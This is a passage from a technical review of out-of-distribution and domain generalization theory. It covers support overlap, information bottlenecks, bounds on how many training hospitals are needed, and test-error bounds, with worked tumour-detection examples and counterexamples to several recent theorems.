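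*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) reaches more specific conclusions for linear classifiers. In its main model, a linear rule applied to the invariant features determines the label, apart from random errors at a fixed rate $q$. The input is an invertible linear mixture of these features and spurious ones. The aim is an error rate of at most $q$ in every possible domain.

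Their Theorem 2 shows that this is impossible without *support overlap*, the requirement that the invariant features of a new domain stay within the range the training domains cover. The theorem assumes that the training features are bounded and that the true rule separates them with a gap.

Suppose there are two invariant features, $a$ and $b$. In the training data, $a$ ranges from 1 to 2 for positive examples and from −2 to −1 for negative ones, while $b$ ranges from −1 to 1 for both. The rules "$a>0$" and "$a+b/2>0$" agree on every training example. For a new example with $a=1$ and $b=-4$, the first rule gives a positive label and the second a negative one. Either rule could be the true one, so any learning algorithm will mislabel this example in one of the two cases, however much data it has from the training domains.

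Support overlap for the invariant features is still not enough for ERM or IRM. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate this with two binary features. The invariant feature equals the label, and the spurious feature agrees with it more than half the time. Suppose a classifier predicts positive when

$$x_{\text{inv}}+0.8\,x_{\text{spu}}\ge 0.9.$$

The classifier is right for all four combinations of 0 and 1, so its training error is zero and it satisfies IRM's condition for the 0-1 loss. If the spurious feature takes only the values 0 and 1 in a new domain, the classifier still makes no errors, even if that feature disagrees with the label every time. But if the spurious feature is 2 throughout the new domain, as it might be with a much darker stain, the classifier labels everything positive, and its error is 50% when the classes are balanced.

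Theorem 3 covers the general case. If each combination of invariant and spurious features in a new domain also occurs in training, both ERM and IRM succeed, and even a classifier that relies on spurious features can be optimal. If the spurious features can leave their training range, both methods can return classifiers that fail.

Ahuja and colleagues address this with an *information bottleneck*, a preference for representations that contain as little information as possible. They choose a classifier whose output has the lowest entropy among those that fit the training data. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. The invariant feature alone has 1 bit of entropy, while both features together have about 1.47 bits. The spurious feature alone also has 1 bit, but its error is 10%. The bottleneck therefore selects the invariant feature.

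Their Theorem 4 proves that this works in the linear model without requiring support overlap for the spurious features. It still requires support overlap for the invariant features and assumes that each spurious feature is a linear function of the invariant features plus independent noise. The noise is essential because dropping an unneeded noisy feature lowers the entropy of the classifier's output.

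On a simulated dataset with three training domains, test error was 0.42 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM, and adding a bottleneck reduced both to 0.00. With six training domains and a bottleneck, the error was 0.02 for ERM but 0.43 for IRM. The theorem applies to exact solutions, whereas the practical method penalizes the variance of the output, and its results depend on the weight of each penalty.

The bottleneck can also remove the wrong feature. If the spurious feature agreed with the label every time in training, it would fit the training data as well as the invariant feature, and the bottleneck would tend to keep whichever was simpler. Similarly, Vuong and colleagues prove that the most compressed representation that is optimal in training loses some of the invariant information unless one of their three further conditions holds. In one of their experiments, making the bottleneck a hundred times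 stronger cut accuracy on sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%.

The two papers agree about the mathematics but make different assumptions about spurious features. Ahuja and colleagues assume they are noisy, while Vuong and colleagues allow them to be simpler than the causal features. A developer who expects a bottleneck to help is assuming that the spurious features in their data are noisy.

### A model of how domains differ

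Specifying how domains change the input is another way to connect the training domains to a new one. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) assumes that a function $G(x,e)$ turns an input $x$ from a common underlying distribution into its version in domain $e$ without changing its label. For tissue slides, $G$ might recolour an image to match a laboratory's stain.

If a classifier gives the same answer for $x$ and $G(x,e)$ in every domain, its error is also the same in every domain, because each mistake on an original image corresponds to a mistake on the transformed image. A low training error then guarantees an equally low test error, even if it is not zero.

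The guarantee depends on how accurately $G$ models the changes between domains. When the transformation is unknown, Robey and colleagues learn it from the training domains. A $G$ learned from three hospitals can reproduce their stains and still misrepresent the stain, scanner or slide thickness at a fourth.

### What training data can refute

Data from the training domains can contradict some of these assumptions, but can't confirm any of them for a new domain. The table lists the evidence that would count against each.

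| Assumption | Training evidence against it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Label-identifiability | The same input has different label probabilities in two domains | Whether labels conflict in the new domain |
| Causal support, or support overlap for invariant features | None | Whether the new domain contains unfamiliar values |
| Invariant encoder | Two versions of one object have different representations | Versions of the object from other domains |
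| Diverse training domains | Two features each occur, but never together | Spurious features with values never seen in training |
| Complete augmentation | A transformation changes the correct label | Whether the list of transformations is complete |
| Linear rule for the labels | No linear classifier has a low error | Whether the same rule holds in the new domain |
| Noisy spurious features | A known spurious feature follows the invariant ones exactly | Spurious features that nobody has identified |
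| Transformation model $G$ | Transformed data from one domain do not match another | Whether $G$ can describe the new domain |

The coloured digits described earlier, a dataset that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, are a case where training data refute label-identifiability within the causal model of Vuong and colleagues. Shape agreed with the label 75% of the time, and colour 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. When shape and colour both pointed to a positive label, the probability of that label was about 0.96 in the first domain and 0.92 in the second. If only causal features determined the label, the two probabilities would be equal. In the test domain, where colour agreed only 10% of the time, the probability was 0.25. (These figures are derived here.)

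A developer could look for such conflicts by training a separate head for each hospital and comparing the heads' predicted probabilities on the same patches. This check is uninformative when the training error is zero, for the same reason that IRM adds no constraint in that case.

Evidence against an assumption doesn't prove that the classifier will fail. In the example with offsets, a natural choice of $G$ adds the same amount to $x_1$ and $x_2$. Adding 1 to both numbers in the first training domain should reproduce the second, but the shifted positives have $x_1$ values from 3 to 5, while the actual positives in the second domain have values from 2 to 4. The training data therefore refute the assumption of a common underlying distribution. The classifier based on $x_1-x_2$ is still perfect in the test domain, because $G$ leaves $s$ unchanged and the training domains cover every value of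 $s$ that occurs there.

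## How many training domains are needed

Data from three hospitals cannot confirm that a representation will behave the same way at a fourth. But if hospitals are random draws from some distribution, as patches are random draws from one hospital, then success at many hospitals is evidence about the next. The number needed depends on what the developer assumes about how hospitals differ, and on whether the guarantee is for the average new hospital or for nearly every one.

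### Counting hospitals instead of patches

The developer first decides what counts as success, for example an error of at most 10% at a hospital. If the finished model succeeds at all $n$ hospitals in a fresh random sample, the zero-failures bound applies to hospitals instead of patches. With 95% confidence, the share of hospitals where the model fails is at most $1-0.05^{1/n}$.

| Hospitals tested, all successes | 1 | 3 | 10 | 59 | 299 |
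|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the share of bad hospitals | 95% | 63% | 26% | 5% | 1% |

One failure among 59 hospitals raises the limit from 5% to about 8%. More patches from the same hospitals do not lower the limit, because they only make the estimate for each hospital more precise.

Few benchmarks have enough domains for a useful limit. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) counted the domains in existing benchmarks. The seven image collections in DomainBed, a widely used test suite, have between three and six domains each. Of the seven WILDS datasets they list, only three have 59 or more, and the tumour data have five. Those five domains are all Dutch hospitals, so even perfect accuracy on them would be little evidence of accuracy at hospitals elsewhere.

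### Why training hospitals do not count

Training selects a model because it does well at the training hospitals, so its success there is not a fair test. Suppose the developer considers 20 rules based on stain colour, and each works at a random half of all hospitals. The chance that a given rule works at all three training hospitals is 1/8, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 93%. Training will then find a rule that works at all three but fails at half of all new hospitals. With ten training hospitals, the chance that at least one rule works at all of them falls to 2%.

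The same problem arises when the developer uses a hospital to choose settings. If the developer holds out each of five hospitals in turn, they train a different model each time, so this does not give five trials of one model either.

Training hospitals provide some evidence, but less than hospitals that weren't used to choose the classifier. Suppose the developer chooses among $K$ classifiers that were fixed in advance. The chance that at least one classifier with a failure rate above $\gamma$ succeeds in all $n$ training hospitals is at most $K(1-\gamma)^n$. To keep this bound below 5% when $\gamma$ is 5%, the developer needs 59 hospitals for one classifier, 117 for 20 and 194 for 1,000.

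A neural network can represent far too many classifiers for counting them to be useful, but many of them succeed and fail at the same hospitals. The number of training domains needed therefore depends on how many different patterns of success and failure the classifiers can produce across hospitals.

### The domain shattering dimension

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) considers a set of classifiers and a probability distribution over a family of domains. The learner sees $n$ domains drawn at random from this distribution and must find a classifier whose error is at most $\tau$ in all but a small share $\gamma$ of new domains. The paper assumes that some classifier in the set has an error slightly below $\tau$ in every domain, but assumes nothing about how the domains are related.

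The classifiers *shatter* a group of domains, with threshold $\tau$ and margin $\alpha$, if for every way of dividing the group in two, some classifier has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in every domain of the first part and above $\tau$ in every domain of the second. The *domain shattering dimension* $d$ is the size of the largest group the classifiers shatter.

For example, let $\tau=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.1$, and suppose there are only two hospitals and four classifiers:

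| Classifier | error at hospital A | error at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All four patterns occur, so $d=2$, and a classifier that succeeds at A may succeed or fail at B. Without classifier 2, every classifier that succeeds at A also succeeds at B, and $d$ falls to 1.

Similar domains keep $d$ small. Suppose that every hospital resembles one of four reference hospitals, perhaps because laboratories use only four staining protocols. Suppose also that whenever a classifier has an error of at most $\tau$ at a hospital or at its reference hospital, its errors at the two differ by at most $\alpha/2$. Then $d$ is at most 4.

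Let $V$ be the *VC dimension* of the classifiers, the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for any family of domains, $d$ is at most of order $V\log(1/\alpha)$. Any set of classifiers that is learnable in a single domain in the standard theory is therefore also learnable across domains. However, $V$ can be enormous for a large neural network.

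Their upper bound on $\gamma$ applies to a learner that picks the classifier whose worst error over the training domains is lowest. Suppose the learner's error estimates are all within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and the best classifier has an error of at most $\tau-\alpha-2\varepsilon$ in every domain. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\gamma \;\le\; C\,\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

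where $C$ is a constant. The proof has four steps.

1. The chosen classifier has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in every training domain, because the best classifier does and the estimates can cost at most $2\varepsilon$.
2. Imagine a second random sample of $n$ domains. A classifier that fails in more than a share $\gamma$ of all domains will probably fail in more than $\gamma n/2$ of these.
3. On the $2n$ domains together, a list of at most $(2n)^{O(d\log 2n)}$ patterns covers all the clear successes and failures that the classifiers can produce.
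4. For any one pattern with that many failures, the chance that a random split puts none of them in the training half is at most $(1-\gamma/4)^n$. Multiplying by the number of patterns and solving for $\gamma$ gives the bound.

This is the earlier calculation with patterns in place of classifiers. The theorem does not specify $C$, so a developer cannot use it to calculate how many hospitals are needed. Even if $C$ were 1, with $d=5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound would exceed 100% for 100 hospitals and would be about 24% for 1,000 and 4% for 10,000.

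Dwork and colleagues prove that no other learner could do much better. For $\delta$ below 1/4, $\gamma$ must be at least of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$, unless $\gamma$ is already a constant. The learner therefore needs about $d/\gamma$ domains, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

The lower bound applies to a stricter error target, which in the example above is below 0.222 instead of 0.3. It also requires adding a partner to the family for each shattered domain. The partner contains that domain's examples with their labels reversed, plus examples that every classifier labels correctly. No classifier has an error below 0.222 on both a domain and its partner, and a learner that has seen neither cannot know which one will occur.

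The bound can fail without these extra domains. For instance, if no two domains share any inputs, one classifier may be best in every domain. A learner that knows the family can then choose that classifier without any training data, however large $d$ is.

### A limit on the average error

Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a hardness result for the error averaged over new domains. They give the learner unlimited data from each of $E$ training domains and compare it with the best possible single classifier. Suppose there are $m$ possible inputs, the available classifiers can label them in every way, and $E$ is at least the VC dimension. For any learning method, there is then some distribution of domains for which the expected excess error is at least

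$$c\,\min\left(\frac{m-1}{Eh},\;\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $h$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the domains are from an even split over the labels. When $h$ is near 0, halving this bound takes four times as many domains. When the domains mostly agree, it takes twice as many.

Unlimited data from each domain cannot make up for having too few domains. Suppose that a stain pattern accompanies tumour at 55% of hospitals and normal tissue at the other 45%. If the pattern is the only clue, the best single rule is to treat it as a sign of tumour. But patches from one hospital, however many there are, show only which group that hospital belongs to. In a random sample of three hospitals, the majority points to the wrong rule about 43% of the time, and in a sample of 101, about 16% of the time.

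The theorem concerns the worst-case distribution of domains, so it does not show that any particular benchmark has too few training domains. Wang, Wu and Zhang use it to explain why methods fail on the coloured digits, which have two training domains. The theorem does not support this explanation, because it assumes that training and test domains are drawn from the same distribution, whereas the test domain of the coloured digits reverses the relation between colour and label by design.

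In another experiment, the strength of the relation between colour and label was random in each training domain, and colour was uninformative in the test domain. Test accuracy with ERM was 67.0% with four training domains, 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192, close to the 75% that shape allows. With IRM it rose from 55.0% to 72.9%. However, the random relations cancel out as the number of domains grows, so colour becomes useless in the pooled training data as well. The results support the claim that more training domains improve accuracy in a typical new domain, but the experiment did not test an extreme one.

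### When a few domains are enough

A developer who assumes more about how domains differ may need far fewer training domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) studies a linear model like that of Wald and colleagues, but with several spurious dimensions. In this model, invariant risk minimization (IRM) reliably discards the spurious features only if there are more training domains than spurious dimensions.

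The following derivation, which is new here, uses a simplified version to show where the threshold comes from. Suppose the spurious features of a patch with label $y=\pm1$ at hospital $i$ are $y\mu_i$ plus noise, where $\mu_i$ is a list of $k$ numbers and the noise has the same distribution at every hospital. A linear score that gives these features weights $w$ is class-conditionally invariant over the training hospitals if $\langle w,\mu_i\rangle$ is the same at each of them.

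Let $k=2$, with $\mu_1=(2,1)$ and $\mu_2=(1,2)$. The weights $(1,1)$ have a dot product of 3 with both $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, so the score is invariant across the two training hospitals and helps predict the label. At a new hospital with $\mu=(-1,-2)$, the dot product is $-3$, and the score favors the wrong label.

A third training hospital with $\mu_3=(1,1)$ exposes the problem, because the weights give 2 there instead of 3. No nonzero weights give the same value at all three hospitals, because the three points do not lie on a line. In general, some nonzero weights always pass the test with $k$ hospitals or fewer, but $k+1$ hospitals rule them all out unless their $\mu_i$ lie in a common line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent.

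Once the spurious weights are zero, the score works equally well at every hospital that the model describes. Wald and colleagues needed only two hospitals because their model has one spurious dimension. The three training hospitals in the tumour benchmark are enough for at most two such dimensions. Differences in dyes, scanners and slide thickness may well involve more, and a developer rarely knows how many.

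### What diversity adds

A third hospital identical to the first would have added nothing in that example. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, go further and argue that large shifts between training domains lead even ERM to an invariant predictor. Their Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on the share of training domains whose true labelling rule differs from the learned one by at least a small amount, and this bound falls as the permitted shift between domains grows.

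The theorem is false. It covers any estimate at all, including one that reverses every label. If all the domains have the same labelling rule, that estimate is wrong in every one of them, whatever the shift in their inputs. The proof relies on Fano's inequality, which gives a *lower* limit on an error rate, and treats it as an upper limit. (This counterexample, and those to the other two 2026 papers below, are new here.)

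In an experiment with coloured digits, Zheng and Teng trained ERM on two domains and measured its accuracy in the usual test domain. Accuracy was 49.5% when colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 50% in the other, and 28.3% when it agreed 90% and 80% of the time.

But the two pairs of domains also differ in how well colour predicts the label in the pooled data. Colour agrees with the label 70% of the time in the first pair and 85% in the second, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both, so shape is the better predictor only in the first pair. ERM ignores which domain an example came from, so two identical domains with 70% agreement would give it the same training data as the first pair. ERM's accuracy therefore differs between the pairs because the overall link between colour and label is weaker in the first.

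Shifts between domains can help methods that compare domains. In the same experiment, IRM's accuracy was 57.4% for the first pair and 15.2% for the second, although the weaker link could also explain part of this difference.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, ask which kinds of diversity help. They divide features into three types. *Domain-invariant* features have the same distribution in all training and target domains, *domain-variant* features vary in distribution between training domains, and *spurious invariant* features have the same distribution in all training domains but a different one in some target domain. Their Theorem 2 bounds the risk in any target domain by the training risk plus terms for domain-variant features, spurious invariant features and differences in labelling. The theorem assumes that the domain-invariant features determine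 the label.

One of the paper's own examples refutes the theorem as stated. All the training cats are black and all the training dogs are white, and in the target domain the colours are swapped. If cats and dogs are equally common, half the animals are black in both training and target data. The definitions don't use labels, so colour counts as domain-invariant. A classifier that uses only colour has no training error, and the other terms of the bound are zero. But all its target predictions are wrong because it swaps the two classes, which marginal invariance does not rule out.

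When we compare features within each class, adding a training domain can reveal that an apparently invariant feature varies, but it cannot make a varying feature look invariant. Ten more collections of black cats and white dogs would not show that colour can vary, but a single white cat would. A developer who can add only one hospital should therefore choose one that differs from the others in as many suspect features as possible.

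Artificial domains can supply some of this variety. Wang, Bai and colleagues tested MixStyle, which blends the style statistics of images from different domains. They counted each combination as a new domain, which raised the number of domains from three to six without adding examples. Average accuracy rose from 62.3% to 78.1% on a collection of digit images, from 75.1% to 79.3% on PACS and from 61.9% to 62.8% on photos and drawings of household and office objects. These blends are not independent draws from the distribution of real domains, so a developer cannot count them as extra hospitals in any of the bounds above.

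### How many examples from each domain

*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) proposes that the number of examples needed per domain falls as the number of domains grows, down to a fixed minimum. This rule is based on a theorem about a single classifier fitted to all the domains. With enough examples, that classifier's average training loss is supposed to come close to what each domain's own best classifier would achieve.

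The proposed rule is unproven because its proof wrongly assumes that the pooled classifier fits the training data at least as well as classifiers fitted separately to each domain. The separate classifiers are the ones that fit at least as well. For example, if two domains have the same inputs and opposite labels, any single classifier has errors that add up to 1 across the two, while each domain's own best classifier makes none.

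The number of examples needed depends on the guarantee. To guarantee low error in nearly every domain, the method of Dwork and colleagues needs on the order of $(V+\log(n/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples from each of the $n$ training domains. This number grows logarithmically with $n$ because the learner must estimate the error in each training domain.

One patch from each of many random hospitals is enough to estimate the *average* error, because the patches are independent draws from the pooled distribution. But we can't tell from these patches how the error rate varies between hospitals. Suppose one model has an error of 25% at every hospital, while another is perfect at three quarters of hospitals and always wrong at the rest. Both get about a quarter of the patches wrong, so we can't distinguish them with one patch per hospital. We can with two, because the second model's mistakes then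 always come in pairs.

### The average hospital and the worst one

Minimizing the average error across domains and minimizing the worst error can favour different models. Dwork and colleagues compare a classifier whose error is 0.3 in every domain with one whose error is 0 in half the domains and 0.5 in the other half. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25, whereas minimizing the worst error selects the first.

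A very low average error limits this conflict. If the average error is 1%, at most 10% of hospitals can have an error above 10%, since otherwise they alone would push the average above 1%.

Neither kind of guarantee covers every possible hospital. A type of hospital that makes up 0.1% of the distribution has a 94% chance of being absent from a random sample of 59 hospitals, and the model could be wrong about every patch from that type. Wang, Bai and colleagues instead seek a bound that holds for any target domain, partly because a probability distribution over all possible domains is hard to define rigorously. Such a guarantee needs assumptions about how domains differ, such as the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

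A buyer cares about their own hospital. After 59 successes at randomly chosen hospitals, the 5% limit is informative about a sixtieth chosen in the same way, but it does not apply to a hospital the buyer already knows to be unusual, such as one with a new type of scanner.

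## Bounding the test error when the conditions hold only approximately

Proposition 2 guarantees zero test error only if the training error is zero and the representations match exactly. A developer whose detector has a 2% training error and representations that nearly match needs a bound that adds up the training error and the remaining mismatch.

### From small mismatches to an error bound

Shui and colleagues prove such a bound in their Theorem 1. It concerns the *balanced error*, the plain average of the error rates on each label, which ignores how common the labels are. Let $b_i$ be the balanced error in training domain $i$ and $b_q$ the balanced error in the test domain. The theorem states that

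$$b_q \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i \;+\; \kappa \;+\; \alpha\,\varepsilon.$$

- $\kappa$ is the class-conditional mismatch among the training domains, the limit introduced earlier on the distance between any two of their distributions $p(z\mid y)$.
- $\varepsilon$ is the distance from the test domain to its nearest training domain, measured on the inputs. For every label, some training domain has a $p(x\mid y)$ within $\varepsilon$ of the test domain's.
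- $\alpha$ is the encoder's *contraction coefficient*, also called the Dobrushin coefficient. If the encoder adds random noise, each input has a whole distribution of representations, and $\alpha$ is the largest distance between the distributions of any two inputs.

The proof takes one label $y$ at a time. Let $p_*$ be the training hospital whose patches with that label are nearest to the new hospital's.

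1. The head is wrong on a certain set of representations. The probability of that set differs between $p_*$ and the new hospital by at most the distance between their distributions $p(z\mid y)$.
2. That distance is at most $\alpha\varepsilon$. The two input distributions have all but a share $\varepsilon$ of their probability in common, and the common part produces the same representations in both. The encoder can separate the remainders by at most $\alpha$.
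3. Nobody knows which training hospital is nearest. But $p_*$ is within $\kappa$ of each of the others, so its error on label $y$ exceeds the average over the training hospitals by at most $\kappa$.
4. Adding these up and averaging over the labels gives the theorem.

With an average balanced training error of 0.02, $\kappa=0.03$, $\varepsilon=0.10$ and $\alpha=1$, the balanced test error is at most 0.15. The $\varepsilon$ term cannot be reduced in general, because in Shui and colleagues' counterexample a leftward shift of 0.2 after a perfect match produces an error of exactly 0.2.

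The $\kappa$ term is unnecessary. For each label, the error at the nearest hospital cannot exceed the error at the worst training hospital, so a developer can replace "average plus $\kappa$" with the worst hospital's error. If the error on both labels is 1%, 2% and 3% at the three hospitals, the bound becomes 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13. This bound, which is derived here, is never weaker than the original and requires only a count of mistakes. It also shows that invariance among the training domains matters here only because it keeps their error rates close together.

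### Why a smoother encoder does not lower this bound

Shui and colleagues read $\alpha$ as a measure of smoothness and conclude that developers should train smoother encoders. But an ordinary encoder is deterministic. It sends each input to a single vector, and two different vectors are at distance 1 in total variation however close they are. So $\alpha=1$ for every nonconstant deterministic encoder, and smoothness lowers this bound only if the encoder is noisy.

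Suppose the encoder does add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate, and let $D$ be the largest distance between two noise-free representations. Then $\alpha$ is about 0.38 when $D=\sigma$, 0.68 when $D=2\sigma$ and 0.95 when $D=4\sigma$. Lemma 2 of Shui and colleagues gives an upper limit on $\alpha$ for this case, but the formula divides the squared distance by the number of dimensions, which the standard formula for Gaussians does not. With 512 dimensions and $D=4\sigma$, the lemma can put $\alpha$ below 0.09 when it is really 0.95. (This correction is derived here.)

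Noise also blurs the classes. With two labels, no head can have a balanced error below $(1-\alpha)/2$, because tumour and normal patches produce distributions at most $\alpha$ apart. At $\alpha=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.10$, the bound is therefore at least 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14, whereas a deterministic encoder with no training error and no mismatch achieves 0.10. Whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the lowest bound that any encoder could reach is the one at $\alpha=1$. (This is also derived here.)

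The training penalty that Shui and colleagues derived from the theorem seems to help. It limits how sharply the encoder responds to small changes in blends of images from different training domains. On PACS, it raised average accuracy by 2 percentage points for ERM and by 3 for the class-conditional method. The theorem can't explain these gains, because the encoders were deterministic.

A bigger weakness is that $\varepsilon$ is measured on raw images. A new stain changes almost every pixel, so $\varepsilon$ may be close to 1 and the bound useless, even for an encoder that discards colour and works perfectly. Stopping the proof after step 1 gives a bound without this problem. Its last term is the distance between the two hospitals' distributions of *representations* for each label, which is zero if the encoder has removed the only difference between the hospitals. Proposition 2 is the special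 case of this bound where every term is zero.

The bound can still be far too pessimistic. In the earlier example where test cats moved from $a$ to $b$, the distance was 0.5 but the error was zero.

### When the mix of labels changes

At zero training error, label shift did no harm under class-conditional invariance. That changes as soon as the error rates are positive and unequal. Suppose a detector is wrong on 1% of normal patches and 20% of tumour patches, and that these rates are the same everywhere. At a hospital where 95% of patches are normal, its error is

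$$0.95\times 0.01 + 0.05\times 0.20 = 0.0195,$$

or 1.95%. At a hospital with equal numbers of each, the error is 10.5%. The model and its representation are the same at both, and only the patients differ.

The balanced error is 10.5% at both hospitals, which is why Shui and colleagues chose it. But with two labels, the ordinary error can be up to twice the balanced error if all the mistakes fall on the label that dominates at the new hospital. A 15% bound on the balanced error therefore allows an ordinary error of nearly 30%.

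A developer can avoid this loss by keeping the labels separate, since steps 1 to 3 bound the error on each label. The buyer can then weight the two bounds by the hospital's own mix of cases.

### The error of the best shared head

The classic bound for two domains comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a fixed encoder, a training domain $p$, a test domain $q$ and two labels, it can be written

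$$e_q(f)\;\le\; e_p(f)+\Delta+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{f'}\big[e_p(f')+e_q(f')\big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of heads, between how often the two heads disagree in one domain and how often they disagree in the other. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single head can achieve on the two domains.

To see why the bound holds, let $f'$ be that best head. In the test domain, $f$ is wrong only where $f'$ is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most $\Delta$ more often in the test domain than in training, and in training they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding the test error of $f'$, the training errors of $f$ and $f'$, and $\Delta$ gives the bound.

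Unlabelled patches from the new hospital are enough to estimate $\Delta$, but estimating $\lambda$ requires labels. If the two classes swap places between hospitals, then $e_p(f)=0$, $\Delta=0$ and $\lambda=1$, so the only nonzero term is the one that can't be estimated without labels. Label shift also contributes to $\lambda$. If the tumour share is 50% at one hospital and 90% at the other, and $p(z)$ is the same at both, then $\lambda$ is at least 0.4.

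Many descriptions treat $\lambda$ as a small constant. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, quote a version in which $\lambda$ depends only on the family of encoders and heads, and they object that this hides differences between representations. A more serious problem is that the inequality can be false in this version. A counterexample, derived here, uses the one-dimensional example from Zhao and colleagues. One rule is right in both domains, so $\lambda$ is zero for any family that contains it. But with the encoder that makes the two domains look alike, the training error and the mismatch in $p(z)$ are both zero, while the test error is 1. For the bound to hold, $\lambda$ must therefore be computed for the encoder in use, and training can raise it.

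### An exact decomposition

Wu and colleagues replace the inequality with an equation. They use the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log$ of the probability that the head gave to the correct label, and they assume that the head outputs exactly the training probabilities $p(y\mid z)$. The test loss is then the training loss plus three terms:

- *Label mismatch*: the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of difference) of $p(y\mid z)$ from $q(y\mid z)$, over the representations in the test domain.
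- *Change in label uncertainty*: how much more uncertain the label is, given the representation, under $q(y\mid z)$ than under $p(y\mid z)$.
- *Change in $p(z)$*: the extra loss if the test domain has more representations at which the training labels were already uncertain.

The earlier table of hospitals A and B illustrates the terms. Hospital A is the training domain, and its only ambiguous value, $z=2$, makes up 20% of its patches. The losses below are in bits and were derived for this report.

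| Version of hospital B | training loss | label mismatch | change in label uncertainty | change in p(z) | test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same p(z) | 0.20 | infinite | 0.65 | 0 | infinite |
| Same p(z\|y) | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Same p(y\|z) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the head assigns probability 1 to tumour for every patch at $z=3$, but a quarter of B's patches there are normal. The cross-entropy is therefore infinite, although the share of wrong predictions is only 0.30. The equation is exact for cross-entropy, but a developer who cares about the share of wrong predictions learns less from it.

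Wu and colleagues also show that the change in $p(z)$ increases the test error by at most $\rho$ times the total variation distance between the two distributions, where $\rho$ is the greatest label uncertainty at any representation in the training domain. If the representation determines the label in training, $\rho$ is zero and the change adds no error. This agrees with the earlier result that distributions can change freely within the regions that each class already occupies.

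The decomposition assumes that both domains produce the same set of representations. Mixing a little random noise into every domain can satisfy this assumption, so Wu and colleagues regard it as harmless, but the noise doesn't provide labels for a region where the training hospitals have no real patches.

A developer can estimate the training loss and $\rho$ from labelled training data. Estimating the change in $p(z)$ requires unlabelled patches from the new hospital, and the other two terms require labelled patches from there. With several training domains, the developer can at least see how much $p(y\mid z)$ differs among them, but Wu and colleagues' bound for that case needs a further term for whether the agreement extends to the test domain.

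### If domains are random draws

Dong, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, assume that all domains come from one probability distribution and that the test domains are independent of the training domains. In return they bound a probability over new domains instead of the error in any particular one. Let $\bar e(f)$ be the average error of a head over all domains, and $e^*$ the lowest average that any head could achieve with the same representation. For the 0-1 loss, their Theorem 12 becomes

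$$P\big\{e_q(f)-\bar e(f)\ge t\big\}\;\le\;\frac{1}{t}\left(\sqrt{\tfrac12 I(z;d)}+2e^*\right),$$

where $I(z;d)$ is the mutual information between a representation and the domain it came from. It is zero under marginal invariance. The term $e^*$ plays the part of $\lambda$, spread over all domains.

The bound is demanding. Suppose a developer wants at most a 5% chance that a new hospital's error exceeds the average by ten percentage points. The bracket must then be no more than 0.005. Even with perfect marginal invariance, $e^*$ would have to be 0.25% or less. And if $e^*$ were zero, $I(z;d)$ could be at most 0.00005 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). With two equally common types of hospital, their distributions $p(z)$ could then be no more than 0.01 apart. If $e^*$ is 5%, the limit on the probability is at least 1, whatever the encoder does. (These figures are derived here.)

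The average $\bar e(f)$ is unknown. To start from the training error instead, Dong and colleagues add a term for how much can be learned about each training domain from the finished model. If there are a hundred equally likely hospitals and each training hospital can be identified from the model, this term alone is more than 10 for the same ten-point gap, so the bound is useless, because a probability can't exceed 1. A developer with three hospitals can't estimate the term either, because it depends on how the model would have turned out with other hospitals.

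Dong and colleagues use the result mainly to guide training. It suggests matching both the representations and the *gradients* (the adjustments that each domain's data would make to the model) across domains. On the coloured digits, a method that matches both had 70.6% test accuracy, compared with 14.0% for ERM. However, they selected the model partly by its accuracy in the test domain, and that domain was not drawn at random in the way the theorem requires.

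### Short movements and changed label shares

Total variation distance takes no account of how far representations move. If every tumour patch at a new hospital lands a hair's breadth from where it would have landed in training, the distance can be 1 although no prediction changes. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, use the *Wasserstein distance* $W_1$ instead, which is the smallest average distance that representations must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Their bound covers a change in label shares at the same time:

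$$R_q\;\le\;R_p+\sum_y |q(y)-p(y)|\,R_{p,y}+L\sum_y q(y)\,W_1\big(q(z\mid y),p(z\mid y)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the mixture of the training domains, $R$ is the average loss, and $R_{p,y}$ is the training loss on label $y$. The loss can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between representations.

Take the detector with errors of 1% and 20%, trained where 95% of patches are normal and moved to a hospital with equal numbers of each. If the representations of each class stay the same, the bound is

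$$0.0195+0.45\times0.01+0.45\times0.20=0.114,$$

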